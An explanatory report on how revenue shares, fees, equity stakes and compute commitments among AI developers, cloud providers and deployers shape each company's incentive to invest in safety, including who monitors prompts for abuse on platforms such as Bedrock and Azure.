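# How revenue sharing between AI developers, cloud providers and deployers affects investment in safety

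## The companies, their safety work and the question

Revenue sharing in the AI industry is the division of what customers pay for an AI model among the companies that supply it. One company trains the model, another may run it on its servers and bill the customer, and a third may build the product the customer uses. Each can invest in safety by using money, staff time or computing power, or by accepting delays, to reduce the chance or size of harm from the model. Each also keeps only part of the revenue, and economists generally expect a party that keeps less of a gain to work less for it. Whether this holds for AI safety is an open question. No public figures appear to compare what companies spend on safety under different kinds of contract, so any answer has to draw on contracts, economic models, other industries and the companies' own conduct.

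### Three roles and three routes to the customer

A developer trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are examples. A cloud provider rents out computing power from its data centres, hosts the developer's model and may resell access to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest. A deployer builds the model into a product or service for end users, such as a bank's help desk or a research tool for lawyers.

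Other writers divide the chain differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) divides it into developer, deployer and user, and treats the cloud mostly as infrastructure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the EU's AI Act as separating model providers, system providers and deployers. Under the Act, a company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model is normally a "system provider", and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the finished system. Neither list has a separate category for a company that only hosts and resells, which is awkward for a study of incentives because this company often collects the money.

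One company can be a developer, a cloud provider and a deployer at once. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), based on internal documents obtained in 2024 from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, notes that the three cloud companies, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also develop and deploy AI. Google trains the Gemini models, uses them in its search page and resells Claude. In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic calls its cloud partners "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The terms of a single contract may therefore be a poor guide to what a company stands to gain. For example, Google earns a fee when a customer picks Claude, but it shares nothing with Anthropic if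 that customer picks Gemini instead.

A model reaches its customers by three main routes. The simplest is direct sale, in which a person subscribes to ChatGPT, or a business pays by usage to connect its software to the developer's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The developer bills the customer but may still owe part of the revenue to another company. The FTC staff cite press reports that the cloud partners receive a share even of revenue from the developers' own APIs.

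The second route is resale. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog and Google's Vertex AI sell access to models through the customer's existing cloud account. For Claude, the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times puts this channel at nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

On the third route, the end user deals only with a deployer. Snap built its "My AI" feature on OpenAI's API. DoorDash, the food delivery company, combines the second and third routes by running a voice assistant on models accessed through Bedrock, so three companies are involved in each call. Some deployers also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own, narrower data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI models on legal data, and notes that the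 developer earns money on the computing power used for this step. A developer can therefore profit from a deployer before the deployer has sold anything.

### What each company spends on safety

The developer's share of the safety work starts with training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes in this work collecting extra data, alignment training (which teaches a model, for example, to refuse to help with misconduct) and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer also tests the model before release and protects its weights, the numbers that determine its output, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the safeguards around it. Delaying a release is the least visible part of the work, but a developer that holds a finished model back for two months of further tests may lose far more in sales than it spends on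 the tests.

Some of developers' safety work has no good substitute further down the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of a model that might repeat sensitive training data, where one fix in the model is more reliable than overlapping safeguards in every product built on it.

A cloud provider can check who its customers are before giving them access, watch for patterns of abuse across accounts, and host the model securely. Microsoft, for example, advertises private networking and content filtering for the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. The FTC staff quote this as a selling point. The sales page is evidence that the features exist, but not of what they cost or how well they work.

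The deployer knows the most about how the product is actually used. It can limit what the product will do, monitor conversations, and have an employee approve outputs such as refunds before they take effect. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, mention safe-mode settings and prompt-writing guidelines among the layers that such companies add. Tsoy imagines competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice when a traveller asks about cancelling a booking. Each agency can train the model further on its own private records, or pay the developer for more safety training on general data. In Tsoy's framework the two kinds of training add up, so one can partly replace the other. This seems fair for bad advice but wrong for much else, because a travel agency cannot protect the model's weights from theft and the developer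 does not know the agency's cancellation terms.

### Ways of paying a partner

A company's gain from its partner's sales depends more on the form of payment than on the amount. The useful measure is the marginal share, the part of each additional dollar of joint revenue that a party keeps. If a cloud provider keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar that customers spend on Claude through its platform, its marginal share is 20 percent.

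| Form of payment | What the partner receives | What one more dollar of sales brings the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | A percentage of sales, whatever its costs | That percentage of the dollar |
| Profit share | A percentage of sales minus agreed costs | That percentage of whatever the costs leave over |
| Fixed fee | An agreed sum per month or year | Nothing, until the parties renegotiate |
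| Fee per token | A price for each small unit of text that the model reads or writes | The margin on the extra tokens, if the sale needs any |
| Equity | Part ownership of another company in the chain | A part of that company's added profit, as dividends or a higher share value |

The fee per token matters because usage-based payments brought in most of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). This fee depends on the amount of text and only loosely on the deployer's sales. A developer earns nothing extra when a deployer raises its price and usage stays the same, but it earns more when the deployer's product starts giving longer answers, even if the deployer sells no more.

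Tsoy contrasts this with a subscription under which the deployer covers the developer's running costs for each token and pays a fixed sum on top. The developer then breaks even on every additional token, so its marginal share is zero. A fixed sum can still reward safety work done before the parties sign, because the fee is not set until then. In Tsoy's sequence, the developer chooses its safety investment before it bargains over fees, and it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

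A partner whose profit share is capped can also have a large total income but a marginal share of zero, because once it reaches the cap it gains nothing from the next dollar of profit. FTC staff reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's share of profit to $92 billion as of January 2025.

Real partnerships mix these forms. Amazon, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic and resells Claude through Bedrock, as Fortune (2026) reported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cloud provider keeps 20 percent of resale revenue and owns 10 percent of the developer. The provider then keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of sales, and the developer receives 80. If the developer spends 30 cents running the model, it makes 50 cents of profit, and the provider's stake in that profit is worth 5 cents. The provider's marginal share is therefore 25 percent, or higher if it also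 sold the developer the computing power to run the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. The percentage in a resale contract can thus understate how much a cloud provider gains from the developer's success.

### Why a partner might do less

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the consequences and cannot check or enforce how much care is taken. For example, a cloud provider may approve new customers with little screening if it earns a fee on every sale and the public blames the developer for misuse.

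A company free rides when it does less because it benefits from what others do. For example, a deployer may skip its own tests because the developer's safety training already protects its product. The industry's structure encourages this, since the developer's training benefits every company that builds on the model, while in Tsoy's framework a deployer's training benefits only that deployer.

External harm is harm to people outside the contract that does not reduce the parties' revenue. For example, when a fraudster pays for tokens and uses the model to write scam letters, strangers are harmed but every company in the chain still earns revenue.

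External harm needs separate treatment because revenue sharing is not why companies lack a commercial reason to prevent it. Even a single company that trained, hosted and sold the model, and kept all the revenue, would have no such reason unless a court or regulator made it pay for the harm. Tsoy's framework covers harm that damages the deployer's reputation or brings it a regulatory penalty, and it excludes catastrophic risks. Findings from this kind of framework apply with more confidence to embarrassing chatbots than to attacks on third parties.

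### Effort that a contract can and cannot reach

If the companies could write all safety work into their contracts, the division of revenue would hardly affect their investment in safety. But some kinds of safety work are easier to write into a contract than others.

A contract can enforce an effort if both sides can describe it in advance and a court can later establish whether it happened. Keeping a named filter switched on and handing over certain test results before launch both qualify. Companies do write the operational details they care about, such as release timing, into these agreements. The FTC staff found at least one partnership that effectively prevented the developer from launching a new model on its own before the cloud partner had it.

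Unenforceable effort is work that the other party sees but cannot prove to a court or specify in a contract. The partnerships in the FTC study may allow the companies to place engineers in each other's offices, where they might notice that the red-teaming before a launch was perfunctory. Even if the contract promised "thorough" testing, a judge would have very little to measure it by.

With hidden effort, the partner cannot observe how much work is done or how well. An outsider can seldom tell whether a deployer's reviewers read the flagged conversations or just click "approve", or how much computing power a developer gives to safety research when other teams want it too.

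Some parts of a single safeguard are easier for outsiders to check than others. Outsiders can check records to see whether a content filter is on. An experienced partner can judge whether its threshold is sensible, but a court probably cannot. Nobody outside the company knows how hard the staff look for the abuse it misses.

A contract can require the filter to stay on and set a penalty for switching it off, and the revenue split then has almost no effect on whether it stays on. If the filter's threshold is poorly chosen, the partner needs to apply pressure that does not depend on a court, by refusing to renew, withholding business or taking its customers elsewhere. That threat is only as strong as the partner's ability to leave, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that moving its workloads to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming".

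Even a credible threat fails when effort is hidden, because the partner does not know when to carry it out. The partner can instead pay for results it can observe, or monitor the work through audits and access to logs. Payment by results works well for frequent, visible errors but badly for rare disasters, since five years without one could reflect either excellent work or luck. With an audit, the partner may learn that the work is poor but still be unable to prove it in court.

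### The question

The question is whether a company that shares revenue does less safety work than it would under another contract, and whether its partner makes up the difference. Answering it requires specifying both the company and the other contract.

A developer that keeps 80 percent of resale revenue gains less from protecting a dollar of sales than a single firm that owns the whole chain and keeps everything. That comparison favours the single firm almost by definition, and few developers could become one. The developer could instead pay the cloud provider a fixed fee and keep all further revenue, which would restore its own reward but remove the provider's. It could also sell only directly. Suppose direct sales would bring in $60 million, resale would bring in $100 million, and a safety measure would prevent the loss of 1 percent of sales. The measure would be worth $600,000 to the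 developer if it sold directly and $800,000 if it shared revenue. Sharing strengthens the incentive here because the reseller has enlarged the market that the measure protects.

Moving ten percentage points of revenue from the developer to the cloud provider weakens the developer's incentive to invest in safety and strengthens the cloud provider's. The effect on overall safety depends on which company's safety work was scarcer and whether either company's work can replace the other's. Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the developer may invest too little.

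The usual argument also assumes that safety work protects revenue, but delaying a release sacrifices it. Suppose a month's delay would cost $100 million in sales but spare the developer $90 million in damage to its reputation, none of which its partners would share. A developer that keeps all the revenue would release on time, but one that keeps 80 percent would lose only $80 million by waiting, so it would wait. These numbers are invented, and how often real release decisions are this close is unknown, but a smaller share of revenue can reduce what a developer loses by delaying a release as well as the revenue it protects through safety work.

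## How the money is divided

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are public in some detail. In both sets, some of the largest payments hardly depend on sales.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Press reports have long said that OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. Microsoft also paid OpenAI part of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, mainly through Azure.

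Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its commercial arm. Microsoft exchanged the capped claim on profits that FTC staff had described for ordinary shares amounting to about 27 percent of the company. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The revenue share would continue until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

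Under an amendment of 27 April 2026, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a total cap. The companies gave no figure for the cap, which press reports put at $38 billion.

At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of sales, and Microsoft would get nothing from further sales under this contract. But the cap can weaken Microsoft's incentive to increase OpenAI's sales years earlier. If Microsoft is confident that OpenAI will reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, an extra dollar of sales today brings it 20 cents sooner but leaves the total at $38 billion. At 5 percent interest, receiving 20 cents now instead of in three years is worth about 3 cents. OpenAI therefore keeps nearly all of the gain from the extra dollar, even though it still pays Microsoft 20 cents at the time. If both companies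 expect sales to fall short of the cap, the 20 cents adds to the total Microsoft receives. The strength of Microsoft's incentive therefore depends on a sales forecast that isn't public.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduces what it loses when the revenue share ends. Suppose that OpenAI spends 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models and that Microsoft still owns 27 percent of the company. While the revenue share lasts, Microsoft gets 20 cents plus 27 percent of the remaining 50 cents, or 33.5 cents. Once OpenAI has reached the cap, Microsoft gets 27 percent of 70 cents, or about 19 cents.

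The end of Microsoft's own payments had a sharper effect. When a bank buys an OpenAI model from Microsoft on Azure, OpenAI no longer receives a percentage of the sale. Unless an unpublished payment has replaced that share, OpenAI has no direct financial reason to protect the sale, though a scandal involving its model on Azure would probably hurt its business with other customers.

### Anthropic's sales through cloud providers

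More figures are public for Anthropic, because a company that offers shares to the public has to publish its accounts. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus of 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later with results through September. Most of the figures here come from press reports on these two filings and on an earlier confidential draft.

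Sales through cloud providers made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting (龙, 2026, *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*). Hindustan Times reports 48 percent for the first half of 2026.

These percentages overstate what Anthropic loses when a cloud sale falls through. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A $100 sale with a $35 fee appears as $100 of revenue and $35 of cost. Anthropic justifies this by saying that it is the "principal", the party that sets the price and delivers the service. OpenAI has told investors that the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. Accounting rules allow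 the method, but a study of incentives needs the amount that Anthropic keeps.

In 2025, cloud sales came to about $2.16 billion and distribution fees to about $351 million. Reuters calculated from these figures that the fees were about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales.

The cut looks more than twice as large in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times reported revenue of $16.3 billion, and cloud sales at 48 percent of that would be about $7.8 billion. Fees to channel partners, the companies that help to sell Claude, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Total fees can't have been much more than $2.8 billion, because the expense line that contains them was $120 million in the first half of 2025. Dividing the fees by the cloud sales gives about 35 cents per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the expense line grew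 16-fold, which would put it nearer $200 million in the first half of 2025, but the profit margins in the same article fit $120 million better. The difference changes the estimate by only a cent or two.

A larger uncertainty is who received the fees. The channel partners include companies other than the three cloud providers, so the cloud providers' average cut could not have been much more than 35 cents. For that cut to have stayed at 16 cents, the other partners would have had to collect about $1.5 billion in six months. Anthropic does pay consulting firms and software companies for help, but the known sums are much smaller. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile by a research vendor, mentions an initial $100 million for Anthropic's partner network.

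A likelier explanation is how the cut is defined. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Amazon has received roughly half of Anthropic's gross profit on sales through Amazon. Gross profit here means sales minus what Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's servers. Under such a formula, the cloud provider's share of each dollar of sales grows whenever running costs fall, even if the contract stays the same. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic had 12 cents of each dollar left after serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later. Half of that would have risen from 6 cents to 42.5 cents.

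The 2024 figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic paid cloud providers a cut of only about $1.3 million that year, according to PYMNTS. Its revenue was near $380 million, judging by the 12-fold growth that Reuters reported for 2025, so cloud sales were about $120 million and the cut was about 1 cent per dollar of those sales. The fit is loose because the margins are averages over all of Anthropic's sales and the terms with Google and Microsoft may be quite different. Still, a fixed percentage of sales would be unlikely to produce a cut that rose from 1 cent to 16 and then to about 35.

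If Amazon takes half of the gross profit from Anthropic's sales on its platform, the two companies split the cost of any safeguard that runs with each request. A filter that added 2 cents of computing per dollar of sales would cost Anthropic 1 cent. Anthropic would pay in full for red-teaming and additional training, because these are not running costs, and would still give Amazon half of any gross profit they added on the platform.

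The fees also exceeded Anthropic's own forecast. PYMNTS reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expected to pay $1.9 billion that year and $6.4 billion in 2027, about a tenth of projected revenue. Anthropic passed the 2026 figure by June. Much of the excess came from higher sales. The forecast implied 2026 revenue of about $19 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts actual revenue at $33.24 billion for the first nine months. But fees in the first half were also about 17 percent of total revenue instead of 10, so either the average cut must have grown faster than Anthropic expected or cloud providers must have brought in more of the sales.

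According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial rules, so the sum is not a measure of dangerous use, but it does show that enforcement can be expensive. When Anthropic cuts off a customer who buys directly, it loses about 85 cents of profit per dollar of sales. If the customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic loses about 50 cents and the cloud provider loses the other 35. As with a delayed release, sharing revenue reduces the developer's loss, but it also gives the cloud provider a reason to dislike the enforcement.

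### Amazon as a customer

Amazon also uses Claude in its own products, including the coding tool Kiro, the workplace assistant Quick and the shopping assistant Alexa for Shopping. Here Amazon is the deployer and pays Anthropic. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI*, which quotes The Information at length, these payments were renegotiated in 2026. Amazon had been paying by the computing hour and will pay by the token from 2027.

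The evidence for the change comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, who also expected it to raise Amazon's costs. An Amazon spokesperson called the claim about costs "incorrect", but the published reply did not dispute the move to tokens. Nothing in the report suggests that the companies changed Amazon's cut on the Claude models it resells to others.

When a safeguard slows a model down, the billing unit determines who pays for the extra computing time. Suppose Anthropic adds a check that makes each answer take 5 percent more computing time. Amazon pays for that time if it is billed by the hour, but if it is billed by the token, its bill stays the same and Anthropic bears the cost, at least until Anthropic raises its prices. Under token billing, Anthropic also earns less from a two-line refusal than from the long answer it replaces.

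Amazon has ways to avoid the higher bill if one comes. According to Parekh, it was considering OpenAI's models and its own Nova models as substitutes. Amazon's engineers have also distilled Claude, which means training a smaller model to imitate its answers, and Amazon has some rights to do this for internal use. Once a distilled model replaces Claude, Anthropic earns nothing from an extra dollar of Amazon's sales. The smaller model may also lack some of Claude's safety training, which Amazon would then have to replace.

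### Computing that Anthropic pays for in any case

Resale fees are small compared with what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Hindustan Times reported that the original prospectus listed at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Its article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also reports a commitment to Amazon of at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. The amended filing raised Google's minimum to about $121.3 billion, according to Sacra. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity.

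Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon for computing averages $11 billion a year. If a careless release drove away a tenth of Anthropic's customers and left a tenth of its Amazon servers idle, Amazon would lose resale fees but still collect the full minimum. Below the minimum, changes in Claude sales don't affect Amazon's computing revenue. Amazon earns a margin on extra computing only above the minimum.

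Anthropic may well be above it at times. It has had more demand than it could serve, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that cost far more than capacity under its long-term contracts, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported. It is unclear how much of that money went to the three cloud providers.

A minimum purchase gives a cloud provider little reason to care about ordinary failures, but it does not protect the provider if the developer cannot pay. Anthropic's amended filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months of September. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, according to Sacra. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slow growth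 could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. A disaster that shut Claude down for a year would therefore threaten Amazon's and Google's computing income, which gives them an interest in preventing one.

For Anthropic, the same commitments raise the cost of losing a sale. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. If the servers are already paid for and would otherwise stand idle, losing a dollar of sales costs Anthropic the full dollar, rather than the 85 cents it would normally keep after running costs. This gives Anthropic more reason to prevent failures that drive customers away, but it also makes holding back a finished model for further tests more expensive. Both effects are weaker if Anthropic can use the idle chips for other work. It probably can,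 because Tom's Hardware found that serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal work.

If Anthropic holds a model back for two months, Amazon loses some resale fees but still receives its minimum payment. A cloud provider on such terms has less reason to press for an early release than one that is paid only a percentage of sales.

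### Shareholders who are also rivals

Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they share in its profits on every sale, including direct sales that bring them no fee. Amazon's economic stake is roughly 9 percent and Google's is at least 6.6 percent, according to Bloomberg calculations cited by Hindustan Times. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of convertible notes (loans it can exchange for shares), equivalent to another 11 percent. The agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent and Google to 14.99 percent, but each company can waive its own limit.

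A 9 percent stake in Anthropic adds less to Amazon's share of each extra dollar of sales than the resale fee does. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar it sells directly, after running costs, and 9 percent of that is nearly 8 cents. It keeps about 50 cents of each dollar sold through Amazon, so the stake adds 4.5 cents to Amazon's fee of up to 35 cents. But in total, the shares may be worth far more than the fees. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, in which the company raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. All channel partners together received about $2.8 billion in fees in the first half of the year. Amazon's gain is on paper and came from the price that new investors paid, but an accident that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amazon far more as a shareholder than as a reseller.

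This stake gives the cloud providers a reason to want good safety work but little power to order it. Anthropic's amended filing describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google can still apply pressure through their contracts, since they supply computing power and collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60 percent of it was to come through these two companies, according to 龙. Anthropic told investors that a dispute over these payments, or a delay in them, could hurt its cash flow.

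Cloud providers share in Anthropic's revenue but also compete with it, which weakens their interest in its success. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic lists among its risks that cloud providers might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power, and that they can see its prices and commercial terms. Suppose a Google Cloud customer spends a dollar on Claude. Google receives up to 35 cents as a fee and about 3 cents through its stake, plus a profit on any computing power it supplies. If the customer switches to Gemini, and Gemini costs about as much to run, Google keeps 85 cents. A safety failure that drives customers from Claude to Gemini on the same platform could therefore leave Google better off, despite its fee and stake in Anthropic. Google loses if those customers move to a competitor on another cloud or give up on AI products altogether.

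Parekh considers Amazon's Nova models weaker competition for Claude, but Amazon has also agreed to sell OpenAI's models and to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. A customer who switches from Claude to an OpenAI model on Amazon's servers remains Amazon's customer. Because Amazon has a stake in both developers, it has less to lose from a failure at either one.

### Who gains from one more dollar

Deployers mostly pay by the token and keep whatever their product earns above that. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, according to Sacra. An imaginary service that charges $3 to review a contract, with the model reading 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000, would pay 30 cents for the model. If the service buys Claude through a cloud provider that keeps 35 percent of that payment, each extra dollar from contract reviews gives the deployer 90 cents before its other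 costs, the cloud provider 3.5 cents, and Anthropic 6.5 cents, from which Anthropic must pay to run the model.

The developer can receive a far smaller share of what the end user pays than of what the deployer pays the cloud provider. A careless deployer risks much more of its own income than of Anthropic's. Anthropic's exposure comes from having thousands of such customers, because one flaw in the model could affect all of them.

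The table shows the marginal shares. Amounts are before running costs unless otherwise noted in the row. Only the last two rows include gains from share ownership.

| Arrangement | What the developer gains from one more dollar | What the cloud provider gains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sells directly and expects to stay below the cap | 80 cents | 20 cents to Microsoft (reported rate) |
| OpenAI sells directly after reaching the cap | $1 | Nothing |
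| Microsoft resells an OpenAI model, since April 2026 | No revenue share | $1 |
| A cloud provider resells Claude, average for 2025 | 84 cents | 16 cents |
| A cloud provider resells Claude, estimate for early 2026 | 65 cents or more | Up to about 35 cents |
| Amazon resells Claude for half of the gross profit, with running costs of 15 cents | 42.5 cents | 42.5 cents, plus any profit on the computing |
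| Anthropic sells Claude directly | $1 | Nothing |
| Amazon sells its own product built on Claude, paying by the token | The price of any extra tokens | The rest of the dollar |
| Anthropic uses computing power within its minimum purchase | The sale, with no added computing bill | Nothing |
| Anthropic uses computing power beyond its minimum purchase | The sale minus the added bill | The profit on the added computing |
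| Amazon owns 9 percent of Anthropic, direct sale | Not applicable | About 8 cents |
| Amazon owns 9 percent of Anthropic, resale | Not applicable | About 4.5 cents |

Several rows can apply to the same sale. When Amazon resells Claude, it may earn the fee, a gain on its shares and a profit on any computing beyond the minimum. Its interest in that sale could approach Anthropic's. When Anthropic sells directly and the computing falls within the minimum, Amazon's interest is only the 8 cents from its shares.

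### Terms that remain undisclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the percentage of the revenue share or the size of its cap. It is also unclear from public accounts which of OpenAI's sales count and whether payments made before April 2026 count toward the cap. These two details affect how soon payments reach the cap and Microsoft stops receiving a share of further sales.

The formula for Anthropic's fee is not publicly known. Reuters derived the 16 cents from totals, and the 35 cents is a similar estimate that includes other partners. No separate rates for Amazon, Google and Microsoft have come to light. The marginal share depends on whether a provider's percentage rises or falls with volume, which can't be determined from an average. Cloud providers' profit on the computing they sell to Anthropic is also unknown, and it could exceed the fee. Separate terms cover other matters,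 such as how long a host keeps customers' data and who indemnifies whom.

None of the reported terms ties a fee, a cap or a minimum purchase to the model's safety. One possible exception is Google's commitment to invest another $20 billion in Anthropic if Anthropic meets performance targets. Hindustan Times does not specify the targets, which could be purely commercial.

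## What each company can see of the others' safety work

None of the known payment terms rewards safety directly, so a company that wants its partners to be careful has to monitor them. How much it can see depends more on who runs the servers than on who bills the customer. The company running the servers can read customers' prompts and the model's outputs, which are the main evidence of misuse.

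### Who reads the prompts

A developer can detect patterns of abuse only in traffic it can see. When Anthropic sells Claude directly, it operates the service, looks for abuse and can close accounts. According to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, in September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking group, which it called Chinese state-sponsored, using its programming tool Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

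On Amazon's Bedrock, AWS runs the models and developers see much less. According to an older version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page of the AWS user guide, AWS checked traffic with classifiers, which are programs that label text by type of harm. Nobody at AWS read the prompts, and AWS did not store or share them. It could send developers "classifier metrics", presumably totals and scores. Anthropic might have learned from these that abuse on Bedrock was rising, but it would not have seen any examples. It could not inspect the traffic itself, because developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models.

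The rules changed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Anthropic's most capable model. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and whose employees might read flagged material (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026).

AWS has since taken over that role. According to the current version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and scans it automatically, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS shares none of the stored text with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. If AWS suspects a violation, it can ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access to one model or to all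 of Bedrock. The rules no longer mention sending metrics to developers, so it is unclear what Anthropic now learns about abuse of Claude on Bedrock.

According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft had a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft ran the abuse detection, stored suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, let authorised employees read them and could suspend the customer. OpenAI had no access to the prompts. Google reserved similar powers over customers who used Gemini on Vertex AI, but Google had also developed the model, so there was no separate developer without access to the prompts.

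When Claude came to Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure and Microsoft handled access and billing. If those terms still hold, Microsoft can earn money from Claude sales but cannot see how Anthropic monitors the model's use. The positions are reversed on Bedrock, where AWS does the monitoring and Anthropic earns money from the sales.

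Anthropic applies the same 30-day minimum retention period to its most capable models on every platform, including Microsoft's Foundry and Google's Agent Platform, the successor to Vertex AI, according to its help page *Covered Models*. It is not clear from these rules whether Google's or Microsoft's employees review flagged Fable traffic, as Amazon's do.

Anthropic's usage policy, enforcement systems and classifiers, which check requests as they arrive, apply to all Fable traffic, even for customers whose data nobody stores. But the classifiers can only stop misuse they recognise. According to NDTV Profit, the prospectus also warns that customer verification varies by access channel, which may make it harder to keep malicious users out.

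Reviewing flagged traffic costs AWS money and can lose it a customer, along with its share of up to about 35 cents of each dollar that the customer spends on Claude. This gives AWS some financial incentive to review lightly. Anthropic depends on AWS's reviewers to catch misuse that could damage Anthropic's reputation. AWS may well do the work properly, since it has its own reputation to protect, but Anthropic has little way of knowing whether the reviewers spend ten minutes or ten seconds on a case.

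### Data retention and lost sales

Anthropic stores Fable data because some attacks can't be seen in a single conversation. A hacker might use ten accounts to ask for ten harmless-looking parts of one program. Software that checks each request and then deletes it would pass all ten. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a monitoring system needs data from different accounts over a meaningful period to connect such requests.

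Customers had practical reasons to object. Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that the June rule destroyed Bedrock's value as a neutral intermediary between customers and developers. US law also requires hospitals to have a special contract with any company that handles patient data for them, and they had signed one with AWS but not necessarily with Anthropic. InfoQ also quotes a German Reddit user who called the rule a "deal breaker", but one comment is weak evidence of what companies did.

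Anthropic wrote in a report that its data retention policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI announced that eligible customers could use its models with zero data retention, meaning that nobody would store their prompts or outputs, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Within a month, Anthropic had offered temporary zero data retention for Fable.

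Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus discusses the problem on page 49. He lists the problem among several possible reasons why Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. The others are a cool reception for three of its Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a seasonal dip in usage.

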